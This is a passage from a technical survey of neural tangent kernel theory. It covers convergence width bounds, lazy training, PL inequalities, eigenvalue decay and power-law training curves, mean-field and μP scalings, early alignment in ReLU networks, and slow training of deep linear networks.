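| Song and Yang | ReLU | incoming | n⁴/d² | 10¹² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | incoming | n⁴/d³ | 10¹⁰ |
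| Razborov | ReLU | incoming | n⁴/d⁴, and at least n | 10⁸ |
| Nguyen (2021) | ReLU | both | n² | 10⁸ |
| Razborov | ReLU | both | n²/d, and at least n | 10⁶ |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | ReLU | both | n^1.25 | 10⁵ |
| Song and colleagues | smooth | both | n^1.5/d, and at least n | 10⁴ |

The last four rows depend on the size of the initial weights in each layer. Razborov points out that rescaling the initial weights has the same effect as training the two layers at different speeds, and that a width slightly above n is enough if the output layer trains sufficiently faster than the incoming weights.

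The dimension d determines which ReLU bound is lowest. With both layers trained, n^1.25 is lower than n²/d only when d is below n^0.75. When d exceeds n, the logarithmic width mentioned earlier is lower still. Ji and Telgarsky proved that a width polynomial in log n is enough for the logistic loss, but Song and colleagues note that this result gives convergence in a weaker sense.

All the widths in the table are far above the minimum suggested by counting parameters. Fitting n arbitrary targets takes about n parameters, or a width of about n/d, which is 100 in the example. Razborov concluded from experiments on synthetic data that convergence extends well beyond the range where the kernel stays nearly fixed, possibly almost down to this minimum. Polaczyk and Cyranka describe the exact boundary as an open question even for networks with one hidden layer.

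### Output scale makes training lazy

Width keeps the kernel nearly fixed in these proofs only because of the factor 1/√m in front of the network. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that the kernel also stays nearly fixed in almost any smooth model, wide or narrow, if the model's initial output is near zero and we multiply the output by a large enough number α.

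The convergence condition 4√n H‖r(0)‖ < λ₀ shows why. Multiplying the output by α multiplies H by α and the kernel by α². If the output starts at zero, the initial residual is −y for every α. The left side therefore grows like α and the right side like α², so a large enough α satisfies the condition whenever λ₀ is positive. With a larger output scale, smaller parameter changes are enough to fit the targets, so the gradients can change less during training.

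A single hidden unit illustrates this. Suppose the output is αab, the target is 1, and training starts at a = 1, b = 0. The difference a² − b² stays equal to 1 during training. With α = 1, the kernel more than doubles, from 1 to about 2.24. With α = 100, b reaches only about 0.01, and the kernel changes by 0.02 per cent.

The output must start near zero because otherwise the initial residual would also grow with the scale α. Chizat and colleagues ensure this either by subtracting the model's initial output or by pairing each hidden unit with another that has the same incoming weights and the opposite output weight. In a wide network with the factor 1/√m, m units could together produce an output of order √m if they all had the same sign. Random output signs make their contributions largely cancel, reducing the initial output to order 1, so the scale is large compared with the output at the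 start. With a factor of 1/m instead, the scale no longer grows with the width, and the kernel can keep changing even in arbitrarily wide networks.

To measure how lazy training will be, Chizat and colleagues use the ratio

κ = ‖r(0)‖ ‖D²f‖/‖J₀‖²,

where ‖D²f‖ measures the size of the second derivatives at the start. When κ is small, a gradient step lowers the loss by a much larger fraction than it changes J. This resembles the convergence condition, but the denominator is the largest eigenvalue of K₀ instead of the smallest. A model can therefore be lazy and still converge very slowly in some directions.

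This happened when Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image-recognition networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They trained each network with cross-entropy, once normally and once with α = 10⁷. The normally trained VGG-11 classified 99.9 per cent of the training images and 89.7 per cent of the test images correctly. The lazy version classified 61.0 per cent of the training images and 61.7 per cent of the test images correctly. For ResNet-18, test accuracy fell from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent. They attribute the low training accuracy to the poor conditioning of the linearised model, meaning a very large spread between its eigenvalues.

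Lazy training can also generalise worse when it does fit the data. In another experiment, a ReLU network with 20 hidden units was trained on 15 points in the plane, with targets computed by a three-unit network. With small initial weights, the 20 units turned towards the directions of the three. With large initial weights they barely moved, although the training loss was close to zero in both cases. In a similar experiment in 100 dimensions, with 50 hidden units and 1,000 points, the test error rose with the size of the initial weights.

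### A local result for finite networks

The condition on the width is a way to guarantee that the kernel changes little, but for a particular network we could try to check this directly. Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, take this approach for deep networks with smooth activation functions. In the revised version of the paper, they consider a region of radius ρ around the start and make three assumptions about the kernel:

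- its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive at the start,
- moving the parameters a distance s within the region changes the kernel by at most Cs, for some constant C,
- Cρ is less than λ₀.

Weyl's inequality then gives the local PL inequality with constant μ = λ₀ − Cρ. Aich and colleagues average both the loss and the kernel over the n data points, which does not change the form of the inequality. Liu and colleagues derive their bound by the same reasoning, with C = 2Λ√n H. Aich and colleagues do not compute C or ρ for any network, so they do not show that μ is positive in any specific case.

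Their convergence theorem also assumes that gradient descent never leaves the region. They proved this in an earlier paper for step sizes that shrink over time, but the new theorem uses a fixed step size. For gradient flow, the trapping argument could show that the trajectory stays in the region if the initial loss is below μρ²/2. The theorem states only that the loss approaches its lowest value in the region, but under their assumptions the loss must tend to zero, because their proof bounds ‖∇L‖² from below by 2μL without subtracting that lowest value.

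Their experiments show that a wider network can leave the region where its kernel is nearly fixed if the steps are too large, so staying in the region is a substantial assumption. They trained networks with four hidden layers to distinguish the digits 3 and 8 in 11,982 MNIST images, using 250 steps of gradient descent, and tracked the smallest kernel eigenvalue on 100 of the images. At a step size of 0.001, the parameters of a network with 512 units per layer moved a distance of 0.17 and the eigenvalue fell by 22 per cent. With 1,024 units per layer, the parameters moved 1.87 and the eigenvalue fell by 83 per cent. Halving the step size for the wider network reduced these figures to 0.16 and 26 per cent.

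Even where the kernel stayed close to its initial value, its smallest eigenvalue explained little of the observed speed of convergence. In the network with 512 units, the eigenvalue settled at about 0.06. With μ set to this value, the theorem guarantees only that the loss falls by about 1.5 per cent over all 250 steps. The gap between the loss and its final value shrank by about 1.5 per cent per step for most of the run.

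The guarantee for the full data set is even weaker. Adding data points cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue of K, and averaging over 11,982 images instead of 100 divides it by about 120. The smallest eigenvalue for all the images is therefore at most about 0.0005, so the guaranteed fall over the whole run is at most 0.013 per cent.

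## When the smallest eigenvalue is zero or too small to matter

Every guarantee so far weakens as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at the start of training gets smaller. The eigenvalue is zero if the data contain repeated inputs or the model has fewer parameters than equations. It is positive but tiny if two inputs are almost identical. When the number of input coordinates is fixed, it shrinks towards zero as the data set grows. These cases affect training very differently, and in several of them the loss still falls quickly.

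### Repeated and nearly repeated inputs

Repeated inputs make K singular at every parameter value, but they do little harm. Suppose two identical inputs have targets y₁ and y₂. Write f for the network's output on both and ȳ for the average target. Their contribution to the loss is

½(f − y₁)² + ½(f − y₂)² = (f − ȳ)² + ¼(y₁ − y₂)².

The last term is constant, so gradient flow evolves as if the pair were a single point with target ȳ and double weight. The loss can still reach zero if the targets agree. If they differ, the constant term remains, but the rest of the loss decays exponentially as long as the eigenvalues of the kernel on the distinct inputs stay bounded away from zero.

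Having too few parameters is more serious. In a linear model K is constant, so the part of the residual in its null space never changes. The rest decays at a rate set by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which Karimi and colleagues identify as the PL constant for least squares. In a nonlinear model the null space changes as the parameters change. The whole residual may come to lie in it, and training then stops at a stationary point that need not be the best fit.

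When two inputs are nearly identical, the speed of training depends on their labels. For two unit inputs at an angle of 1° and a wide ReLU network in which only the incoming weights are trained, the two-input calculation gave eigenvalues of 0.0029 and 0.997. If the outputs start at zero and both targets are 1, the residual lies entirely along the eigenvector of the larger eigenvalue, and the loss falls to 1 per cent of its initial value by t = 2.3. If the targets are 1 and −1, the same reduction takes until about t = 800. Near-duplicates with the same label therefore barely slow training, but mislabelled ones can take hundreds of times longer to fit.

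### Why more data drives the eigenvalue to zero

A large data set in a fixed number of dimensions must contain close pairs. If we place n random points on a circle, the smallest gap between neighbours averages 1/n² of a full turn. When only the incoming weights train, the smallest eigenvalue for a close pair is about equal to the gap as a fraction of a turn. For 1,000 points, λ_min(K) is therefore at most about one millionth. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) makes the same point about the bound of Karhadkar and co-authors, which requires a minimum separation between the inputs. The bound holds at any depth, but the separation can shrink as the data set grows, which lowers the guaranteed eigenvalue.

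To see what happens to the other eigenvalues, we need to compare data sets of different sizes, so from here on the loss averages over the data, which replaces K with K/n. As n grows, K/n approaches an operator on functions,

(Tg)(x) = ∫ K(x, x′) g(x′) dP(x′),

where P is the distribution of the inputs. The eigenvalues of T add up to the average of K(x, x), which is finite. If P is continuous, T typically has infinitely many positive eigenvalues, and infinitely many positive numbers with a finite sum must tend to zero.

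Therefore, no single exponential rate holds for every target. For any rate μ > 0, T has an eigenvalue λ below μ, and if the initial error is the corresponding eigenfunction, the loss decays only as exp(−2λt). With a fixed kernel whose eigenvalues are all positive, the loss still tends to zero for every target, but the time needed to reduce it by a given factor can be arbitrarily long, depending on the target.

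How fast the eigenvalues fall depends on how smooth the kernel is. The tangent kernel of a ReLU network has a kink at x = x′, because it drops in proportion to the distance between the inputs. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Universal scaling laws in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, use a general theorem about such kernels to find the rate. Roughly, T multiplies a wave of frequency q by a factor of order q^(−(d+1)), and about q^d independent waves have frequencies below q. The i-th eigenvalue therefore corresponds to a frequency of about i^(1/d) and has size of order i^(−(d+1)/d). *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) proves the same rate on general domains.

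### Power laws instead of exponentials

Suppose that the eigenvalues are λᵢ = i^(−b) and that the squared components of the initial error are cᵢ² = i^(−a), with a > 1 so that the loss is finite. (These exponents have nothing to do with the network's weights.) The loss is

L(t) = ½ Σᵢ i^(−a) exp(−2i^(−b)t).

By time t, the components with i well below (2t)^(1/b) have almost vanished, while those well above it have barely changed. What remains is the tail of Σ i^(−a) beyond i = (2t)^(1/b), which is of order t^(−(a−1)/b). Replacing the sum with an integral gives the constant as well:

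L(t) ≈ (1/(2b)) Γ((a−1)/b) (2t)^(−(a−1)/b),

where Γ is the gamma function. This agrees with the formula of Velikanov and Yarotsky, whose loss also has the factor ½.

They calculated the exponents for two kinds of target. When a shallow ReLU network learns the indicator function of a region, which is 1 inside and 0 outside, the loss falls as t^(−1/(d+1)). When the target is the output of a random wide ReLU network, it falls as t^(−3/(d+1)). The loss followed these laws in simulations with 10,000 data points in two and four dimensions and a network of width 3,000. The exponents become very small in high dimensions, so with d = 9, halving the loss for an indicator function requires training for about 1,000 times as long.

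Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, derive the same exponent (a−1)/b and add the effects of limited data and limited model size. They replace the features of the infinitely wide network with N random combinations of them and train on P examples. If only one resource is scarce, the test loss falls as t^(−(a−1)/b) in training time, as P^(−min(a−1, 2b)) in data, or as N^(−min(a−1, 2b)) in model size. They chose power-law spectra because tangent-kernel spectra measured on realistic data sets look like power laws.

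*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* notes that the problem is effectively finite-dimensional when the decay exponent a is above 1, since a few large components then carry most of the loss. Word frequencies do not meet this condition, because the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. Suppose λᵢ and cᵢ² both equal 1/i for i up to the vocabulary size N. The fraction of the loss that remains at time t is then roughly 1 − log t/log N. Halving the loss takes time of order √N, and reducing it to a tenth takes time of order N^0.9, so both times grow with the vocabulary.

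Statistical learning theory has polynomial rates too. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, study training in which each step uses one new random example, a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting values, and the final network averages the parameters over all steps. After T steps, the expected error on new data exceeds the lowest possible error by at most order

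T^(−2rb/(2rb+1)),

where r, between ½ and 1, measures how well the target matches the kernel's large eigenvalues. In the power-law example, 2rb is about a − 1, so the exponent is about (a−1)/a. This is smaller than the exponent (a−1)/b for training time because the examples are noisy and each appears only once. No method can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions.

Their proof does not need a positive smallest eigenvalue. They show that for any number of steps and any tolerance, a sufficiently wide network stays within that tolerance of the corresponding kernel method for that many steps. This does not guarantee that a network of fixed width stays close indefinitely.

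Current optimisation research also studies power-law spectra. One experiment in *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) froze the body of a tiny Transformer language model and trained only its final linear layer on squared error, which makes the loss exactly quadratic. The paper fits a power law to the lower edge of the spectrum and predicts a corresponding power-law decline in the loss over an intermediate period. The predicted exponent is larger by one for the training loss than for the test loss. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) uses quadratics with power-law spectra to explain why language-model losses split into an irreducible part, a part due to finite model size and a part due to incomplete optimisation.

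### Bach's objection

Karimi and colleagues recall that Francis Bach raised a related objection when they presented the PL inequality at a workshop in 2015. The constant μ may be so small that, for any realistic number of steps, the exponential bound is weaker than the ordinary bound for convex functions, which falls only as 1/t.

The convex bound is easy to prove for gradient flow. If L is convex and w* is a minimiser, the quantity t(L(w) − L*) + ½‖w − w*‖² never increases, so

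L(w(t)) − L* ≤ ‖w(0) − w*‖²/(2t).

The comparison makes sense in the lazy regime because the loss of the network's linear approximation is convex, although the network's own loss is not. The power-law example with a = b = 2 has the exponents for a ReLU network that learns a step function of one variable. With 1,000 components, the smallest eigenvalue is one millionth, and the squared distance to the nearest solution is Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ = 1,000. The table gives the loss and the two bounds as percentages of the initial loss.

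| Time | Actual loss | Bound from λ_min | Convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 99.8 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 98 | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.064 | 82 | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0017 | 14 | 0.061 |

The exponential bound becomes tighter than the convex one only at about t = 4.4 million, so Bach is right in this example. With infinitely many components, however, the sum Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ is finite only if a > b + 1, which is also the condition for the loss to fall faster than 1/t. For rougher targets, such as this step function, the distance to a solution is infinite, so the convex bound is infinite too.

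Bach's objection applies to the bound, and training is far faster than either bound in the table. The λ_min bound gives the decay rate for a residual that lies entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Here the first 100 components carry 99.5 per cent of the initial loss, and each decays at least as fast as exp(−t/5,000). The lecture notes *Convex Quadratics II* generalise this reply by deriving guarantees from the entire spectrum instead of its two extreme eigenvalues. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2024) give upper and lower bounds of this type for gradient descent and several related methods.

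Such guarantees depend on the targets, and are much weaker for random labels like those of Arora and colleagues.

### An inequality required only above a threshold

In practice training usually stops before the loss reaches zero, so we need the PL inequality only until then. Liu and colleagues define a relaxed version, which requires

‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ 2μL(w) wherever L(w) ≥ ε

in a ball around the start. Below the threshold ε, the landscape can have any shape and may contain local minima. They had in mind models with billions of parameters trained on comparably large data sets, for which an exact fit may not exist. They conjecture that many such systems behave as if they were overparameterised between initialisation and the point where training stops.

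The trapping argument carries over almost unchanged. While the loss is above ε, it decays at least as fast as exp(−2μt), and the path has length at most √(2/μ)(√L(0) − √ε). If the radius of the ball exceeds this length, gradient flow reaches loss ε inside the ball by time t = log(L(0)/ε)/(2μ). Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size, and another for training on random batches. Neither result requires squared error. Liu and colleagues leave open which underparameterised networks satisfy the condition.

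The gain comes from a constant μ that can be much larger than λ_min. Suppose that the kernel is constant and that the components of the initial residual beyond the k-th have total squared length at most ε. These components can only shrink. As long as L ≥ ε, the first k components therefore have squared length at least 2L − ε ≥ L, and

‖∇L‖² = rᵀKr ≥ λₖL.

So the relaxed inequality holds along the path with μ = λₖ/2. In the step-function example, with ε set to 1 per cent of the initial loss, k = 108 is enough and μ is about 43 times λ_min. The guaranteed time to reach the threshold drops from 2.3 million to about 54,000. The actual time is about 1,300, so the improved bound still overestimates it by a factor of about 40.

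The constant μ depends on ε, because a lower threshold requires more components and a smaller λₖ. The formula for the time therefore depends on ε through μ as well as directly. For infinite data, this dependence turns the exponential bounds back into a power law.

### Convergence with more data than parameters

Robin and colleagues prove convergence for models whose kernel must be singular because they have finitely many parameters but infinitely many data points. Their one-parameter example showed that the Rayleigh quotient of the actual residual can stay positive even when λ_min is zero. To apply this idea to larger models, they look for a single direction in parameter space that reduces the error.

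For a two-layer network, the argument runs as follows. Let g be the network's error as a function of the input, and let L = ½‖g‖², where ‖g‖² averages g² over the data distribution. (Robin and colleagues omit the ½, which changes only constants.) Suppose that some parameter change ν would reduce the loss to at most ε if the network were linear in its parameters, so that ½‖g + Jν‖² ≤ ε. Expanding the square gives

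−∇L·ν = −⟨g, Jν⟩ ≥ L − ε, and therefore ‖∇L‖ ≥ (L − ε)/‖ν‖.

A wide enough random network has such a direction, because its hidden units can approximate any continuous target on a bounded region. Robin and colleagues show that, with high probability over the initial weights, ‖ν‖ is at most c plus the distance the parameters have moved, where the constant c does not depend on the width.

The gradient bound is now proportional to the excess loss h = L − ε instead of its square root, and it weakens as the parameters move away. If s is the length of the path so far, the bound implies that h(s + c) never increases. Hence s + c is at most c h(0)/h, and

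dh/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −h⁴/(c²h(0)²).

Integrating shows that h falls at least as fast as t^(−1/3). Gradient flow therefore brings the average loss over the whole data distribution as close to zero as desired, provided the network is wide enough. The result holds for any continuous target and any Lipschitz activation function that is not a polynomial. The required width is finite even though the data are infinite, but Robin and colleagues acknowledge that it is very large.

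They also have a result for a much smaller model, a sum of m sine waves with trainable amplitudes and frequencies, where the target has the same form. The training data cover a finite window of the signal, so there are infinitely many data points and only 2m parameters. The Rayleigh quotient has a positive lower bound if the true frequencies are far enough apart, each estimated frequency is close to its true value, and no amplitude is too small. This gives a PL inequality near the solution. The result does not explain how training from a random start would find roughly correct frequencies.

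### What depth does to the kernel

Extra layers can separate inputs that a shallow network does not. *MLPs at the EOC* (Terjék and González-Sánchez, 2025) analyses infinitely wide networks of increasing depth. The edge of chaos (EOC) is an initial weight scale at which signals and gradients neither explode nor vanish across many layers. The activations of two inputs become more alike with each layer. If θ is the angle between these activations, 1/sin(θ/2) grows by about 0.21 per layer for the ReLU and by about 0.42 for the absolute value |z|.

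Surprisingly, the tangent kernel distinguishes the inputs better as layers are added. A weight's effect on the output passes through all the later layers, and at each of them the gradients for two inputs become a little less aligned. These small losses add up over many layers. For unit inputs, the recursion of Terjék and González-Sánchez implies that each off-diagonal entry of the limit kernel tends to a quarter of the diagonal entries as depth grows. For two inputs 10° apart, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.04 times the diagonal entry with two layers. With 50 layers, the ratio is about 0.52 for the ReLU and 0.62 for the absolute value, and it tends to 0.75 for both. Terjék and González-Sánchez prove that the absolute value converges to this limit fastest among the piecewise linear functions they consider.

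The kernel is still poorly conditioned for large data sets, because in the limit the eigenvector with all entries equal has an eigenvalue 1 + n/3 times as large as each of the others. The limiting kernel also has the same value for every pair of different inputs, so it carries no information about which inputs resemble each other. Other design choices also affect the conditioning. Tian and colleagues prove that the largest singular value of their depth-induced kernel grows at most quadratically with the number of shortcut connections. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) uses the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue to explain the advantage of gated linear units, which multiply two transformed copies of their input.

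All of these depth calculations except that of Tian and colleagues let the width go to infinity first. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the answer changes when the depth ℓ is comparable to the width m. They proved that, for a random ReLU network, the mean of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the mean of K(x, x) is of order

exp(5ℓ/m).

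The 5 is a variance. With Gaussian weights, each layer multiplies the squared length of the activations by an average of m independent numbers with mean 1 and variance 5. The mean square of that factor is 1 + 5/m, so the mean square of the product over ℓ layers is about exp(5ℓ/m). With 50 layers of 100 units, the standard deviation of the squared length is more than three times its mean. A few very large random draws account for much of the mean, and a typical draw is well below it. In such cases the limit kernel is a poor guide to the smallest eigenvalue of an actual network's kernel, so using depth to separate similar inputs requires a width well above 5ℓ.

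Hanin and Nica also calculated how much K(x, x) changes when the network takes one training step on x. Relative to its mean and per unit of step size, the average change is of order

(ℓ²/(md)) exp(5ℓ/m).

At fixed depth this is of order 1/m. If the depth, the width and the input dimension d are all comparable, the change in the kernel is of the same order as the kernel itself. But training such networks is numerically unstable unless ℓ/m is fairly small. Hanin and Nica conjecture that there is a regime, with ℓ/m small but not zero, in which networks train stably and their kernels still adapt to the data.

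## When training moves the kernel

The proof that width keeps the kernel nearly fixed depends on scaling the output of a network of width m by 1/√m. If the factor is 1/m instead, the proof fails at any width, because training moves each hidden unit's weights by an amount that does not shrink as m grows. The network can then learn features, but the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialisation no longer bounds how small that eigenvalue can become during training.

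### Scalings that let features move

Consider the two-layer network f(x) = (1/m) Σₖ aₖ σ(bₖ·x). Each derivative of the output is now of order 1/m, so K is of order 1/m as well, and wider networks train more slowly. To compensate, we run time m times faster, so that dw/dt = −m∇L. The weights of hidden unit k then follow

daₖ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ σ(bₖ·xᵢ) and dbₖ/dt = −aₖ Σᵢ rᵢ σ′(bₖ·xᵢ) xᵢ,

and the residual follows dr/dt = −(mK)r. The matrix mK is the same average over hidden units that gave the kernel under the 1/√m scaling, and it takes over the kernel's role here.

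The width m does not appear in the equations for the weights, so each weight moves by order 1 while the network fits the data. The same residuals drive all the units, so their changes do not average out, and the kernel also changes by order 1. With the factor 1/√m and ordinary time, both right-hand sides would contain an extra 1/√m.

If m linear units all start with the same weights, they behave like the earlier example of a single linear unit with output scale α, where α = √m under the 1/√m scaling but α = 1 under the 1/m scaling. Under the 1/m scaling, the kernel therefore changes by the same amount at every width.

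Under the 1/√m scaling, widening the network helps satisfy the convergence condition 4√n H‖r(0)‖ < λ₀, because it lowers the second-derivative bound H and leaves λ₀ unchanged. Widening doesn't help under the 1/m scaling, where both sides shrink like 1/m. For the hyperbolic tangent network with fixed output signs, 100 unit inputs and targets of ±1, the left side is then about 308/m and λ₀ is at most 1/m, so the condition fails at every width.

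Researchers call this the mean-field scaling because each unit responds only to the combined output of all the others. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* uses this scaling, including for its faster convergence time.

Deeper networks need a different scaling, because if every layer after the first has a factor of 1/m, the random contributions to each unit nearly cancel and the signal dies out within a few layers. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) avoids this with the maximal-update scaling, or μP. μP keeps hidden weights at their usual random size of about 1/√m, makes only the output weights smaller, at about 1/m, and sets a separate step size for each layer. Each hidden weight then moves by only about 1/m, but the m changes feeding into a unit line up with the activity of the layer below, so together they shift the unit's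 input by order 1. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

Yang and Hu studied a family of scalings, defined by how the weights, their initial sizes and the step size depend on width. They excluded scalings for which training blows up or stands still in the infinite-width limit. Each remaining scaling gives either features that move or training with a fixed kernel, but not both. The default scaling in common software belongs to the fixed-kernel group, because its step size has to shrink like 1/m to keep training stable. The theorem assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with width, and networks of ordinary width can still learn features under the default scaling.

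In *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the scalings on three-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how far the first layer's features moved and the smallest eigenvalue of the features' Gram matrix. As width grew, the features stayed near their starting values under the default scaling. With factors of 1/m in all later layers, the features moved but the eigenvalue fell towards zero. Only μP combined substantial feature movement with an eigenvalue that stayed away from zero.

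### Three things a moving kernel can do

Most of the proof still holds when the kernel changes during training. The equation dr/dt = −Kr stays exact, and the loss is still L(0) exp(−2∫ρ dt), where ρ is the Rayleigh quotient of the current residual. But we lose the lower bound on ρ, because Weyl's inequality guarantees a positive λ_min only while the kernel has changed by less than λ₀, and a change of order 1 is usually far larger than that.

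After that point, the kernel can degenerate in the direction of the residual so quickly that the integral of ρ stays finite, and training stalls at a positive loss. It can also come close to zero and then recover, which delays training, or grow in the directions where the error lies, which speeds training up. The one-unit network showed all three behaviours, depending on its starting point. There are proofs that larger networks can also stall or have long delays.

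### Early alignment

Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove that a two-layer ReLU network can fail to fit three points even when it is infinitely wide. In one example, the inputs are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. The second coordinate acts as a bias, so the inputs are effectively three points on a line, with a low target in the middle. Two hidden units are enough to fit them, one rising to the left and one to the right.

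Training starts from small weights under the mean-field scaling. The output is close to zero at first, so the residual is close to −y, and unit k follows

daₖ/dt = bₖ·D and dbₖ/dt = aₖD,

where D is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the inputs on which the unit is active. (Boursier and Flammarion average the loss over the data, which only changes the speed.) The ratio v = bₖ/aₖ then satisfies

dv/dt = D − (v·D)v.

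The size of the weights does not appear in this equation, so a unit with a positive output weight turns towards D at a speed independent of that size. Its weights grow at most exponentially, so if they start at size s, they need a time of order log(1/s) to become large. For small s, the units therefore settle on their directions before the output changes noticeably. This is early alignment, which Maennel and co-authors first described in 2018.

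In the example, all the units with positive output weights end up pointing straight up, except those that are inactive on every point, which never move. A unit active only on the left point turns towards (−0.9, 1) and becomes active on the other two points on the way. Once a unit is active on all three, D is (0, 2.1), so the unit turns to point straight up.

The aligned units then grow together and behave like a single unit. That unit is active on all three inputs, so it can only produce a linear function of them, and it converges to the least-squares fit, which is 0.7 at every point. The loss falls from about 1.0 to 0.27 and stays there.

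No other unit can improve the fit. The residual is now (−0.3, 0.6, −0.3), so the output is too high at the middle input. The ReLU is convex and the middle input lies halfway between the outer two, so a unit's output there is never more than the average of its outputs at the outer two. Adding a unit with a negative output weight therefore cannot lower the loss. A unit with a positive output weight that responded only to one of the outer inputs would help, but after the alignment no unit's weights point in such a direction.

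The same failure is visible in the kernel K. K is invertible when a wide network is randomly initialised, because no two inputs are parallel. By the end of training, each unit is active on all three inputs or on none, so the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters are linear in the input. The first and third inputs sum to twice the second, so the corresponding rows of J satisfy the same relation. K is therefore singular, with null vector (1, −2, 1), and the residual is a multiple of this vector.

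As part of their proof that training fails, Boursier and Flammarion prove a local PL inequality for the last phase. It holds around a stationary point that does not fit the data, with the loss measured relative to its positive value there instead of zero. The network therefore converges exponentially fast to a solution that does not fit the data.

The theorem holds for an open set of data around such examples, and how small the initial weights must be does not depend on the width. It requires each output weight to start at least as large as the length of the unit's incoming weight vector, which stops output weights from changing sign. Without this condition, training succeeds on the three points, but Boursier and Flammarion saw it still fail on a more complicated data set, where the network became equivalent to one with 5 units when 8 were necessary. The known convergence theorems for infinitely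 wide networks avoid the problem by assuming a differentiable activation function or infinitely many data points.

Early alignment is often harmless. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* makes the same assumption about the output weights but takes nearly perpendicular inputs, and proves that training reaches zero loss from any initial scale. Such inputs interact too weakly to pull all the units into one direction. In an experiment in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), 50 units split between two directions, one for each class, and the loss then dropped sharply twice and came close to zero. According to the review *Compressive Sensing* (2026), how far any of this extends to networks with more than two layers seems to be wide open.

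### Long delays in deep linear networks

A network can also be guaranteed to reach zero loss and still take far too long. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks with k layers, one linear unit per layer, and a single training point with input 1. The output is the product of the k weights, and the kernel is

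K = Σⱼ (Πᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢ)².

Each term is the square of a product of k − 1 weights, so if the weights drop somewhat below 1, K becomes exponentially small in the depth.

Suppose the target is −1 and the weights start near 1. The output starts positive, so it has to pass through zero to reach the target, and some weight has to change sign. Under gradient flow, the differences between the squares of the weights stay constant. If one weight starts at 0.8 and the others at 1, the others have fallen to 0.6 when the smallest reaches zero. At that point only one term of K is nonzero, and it equals 0.6^(2(k−1)).

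| Depth k | K at the start | K when the output crosses zero | Time until the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8 | 0.002 | 7 |
| 20 | 13 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,900 |
| 40 | 26 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 55 million |

Leaving the flat region on the other side takes about as long again. Then the kernel recovers and the loss decays exponentially to zero. From the initial kernel alone, one would expect deeper networks to train faster, since their K starts out larger.

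Shamir proved that, for a broad class of losses including this one, gradient descent from weights near 1 needs a number of steps that grows at least exponentially with the depth. For squared error, a nearly matching upper bound shows that training eventually succeeds. Training is also exponentially slow from the usual random initialisation, with mean zero and variance 1, but there the kernel is tiny from the start because a product of many such weights is typically close to zero.

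One unit per layer is an extreme case because a single number must pass through zero to change sign, while a matrix can usually go around the flat region. Shamir tested networks of two to eight layers with 25-by-25 weight matrices and the negative identity matrix as the target. Training time still appeared to grow exponentially with depth under the usual random initialisation and one very close to the identity, but not when the matrices started at the identity plus larger random perturbations. In further experiments with other losses, exponential delays were not particularly common.

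### How much kernels move in practice

Researchers often compare the kernel at two times by treating each matrix as one long vector and computing 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This quantity, the kernel's rotation, is zero if training has only rescaled the kernel. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked it for ResNet-20, a 20-layer image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel rotated rapidly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly and at a constant rate.

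To test whether the new kernel was better, they also trained the network normally for a while, then replaced it with its linear approximation and continued training. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error from switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs matched the full 200 epochs of ordinary training. The real network kept its early advantage over its linear approximation even with very small steps, so the kernel's movement was not merely a side effect of large steps.

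Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, to distinguish aeroplanes from frogs in 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. The networks had 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels (the analogue of width), and the loss was the summed squared error. They computed the kernel on 256 images before and after training, and repeated the experiment with fully connected networks.

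Kernels generally rotated more in networks that were deep relative to their width. In fully connected networks that were shallow relative to their width, the kernel stayed nearly constant for two of the three initial weight scales, as the theory predicts. In the corresponding convolutional networks, the kernel hardly rotated, but its total change was about as large as the kernel itself, so it mainly changed in size. A bound that assumes a fixed kernel fails in this case, although training would be faster if the kernel only grew. Even a kernel that varied little between random initialisations could rotate substantially during training.

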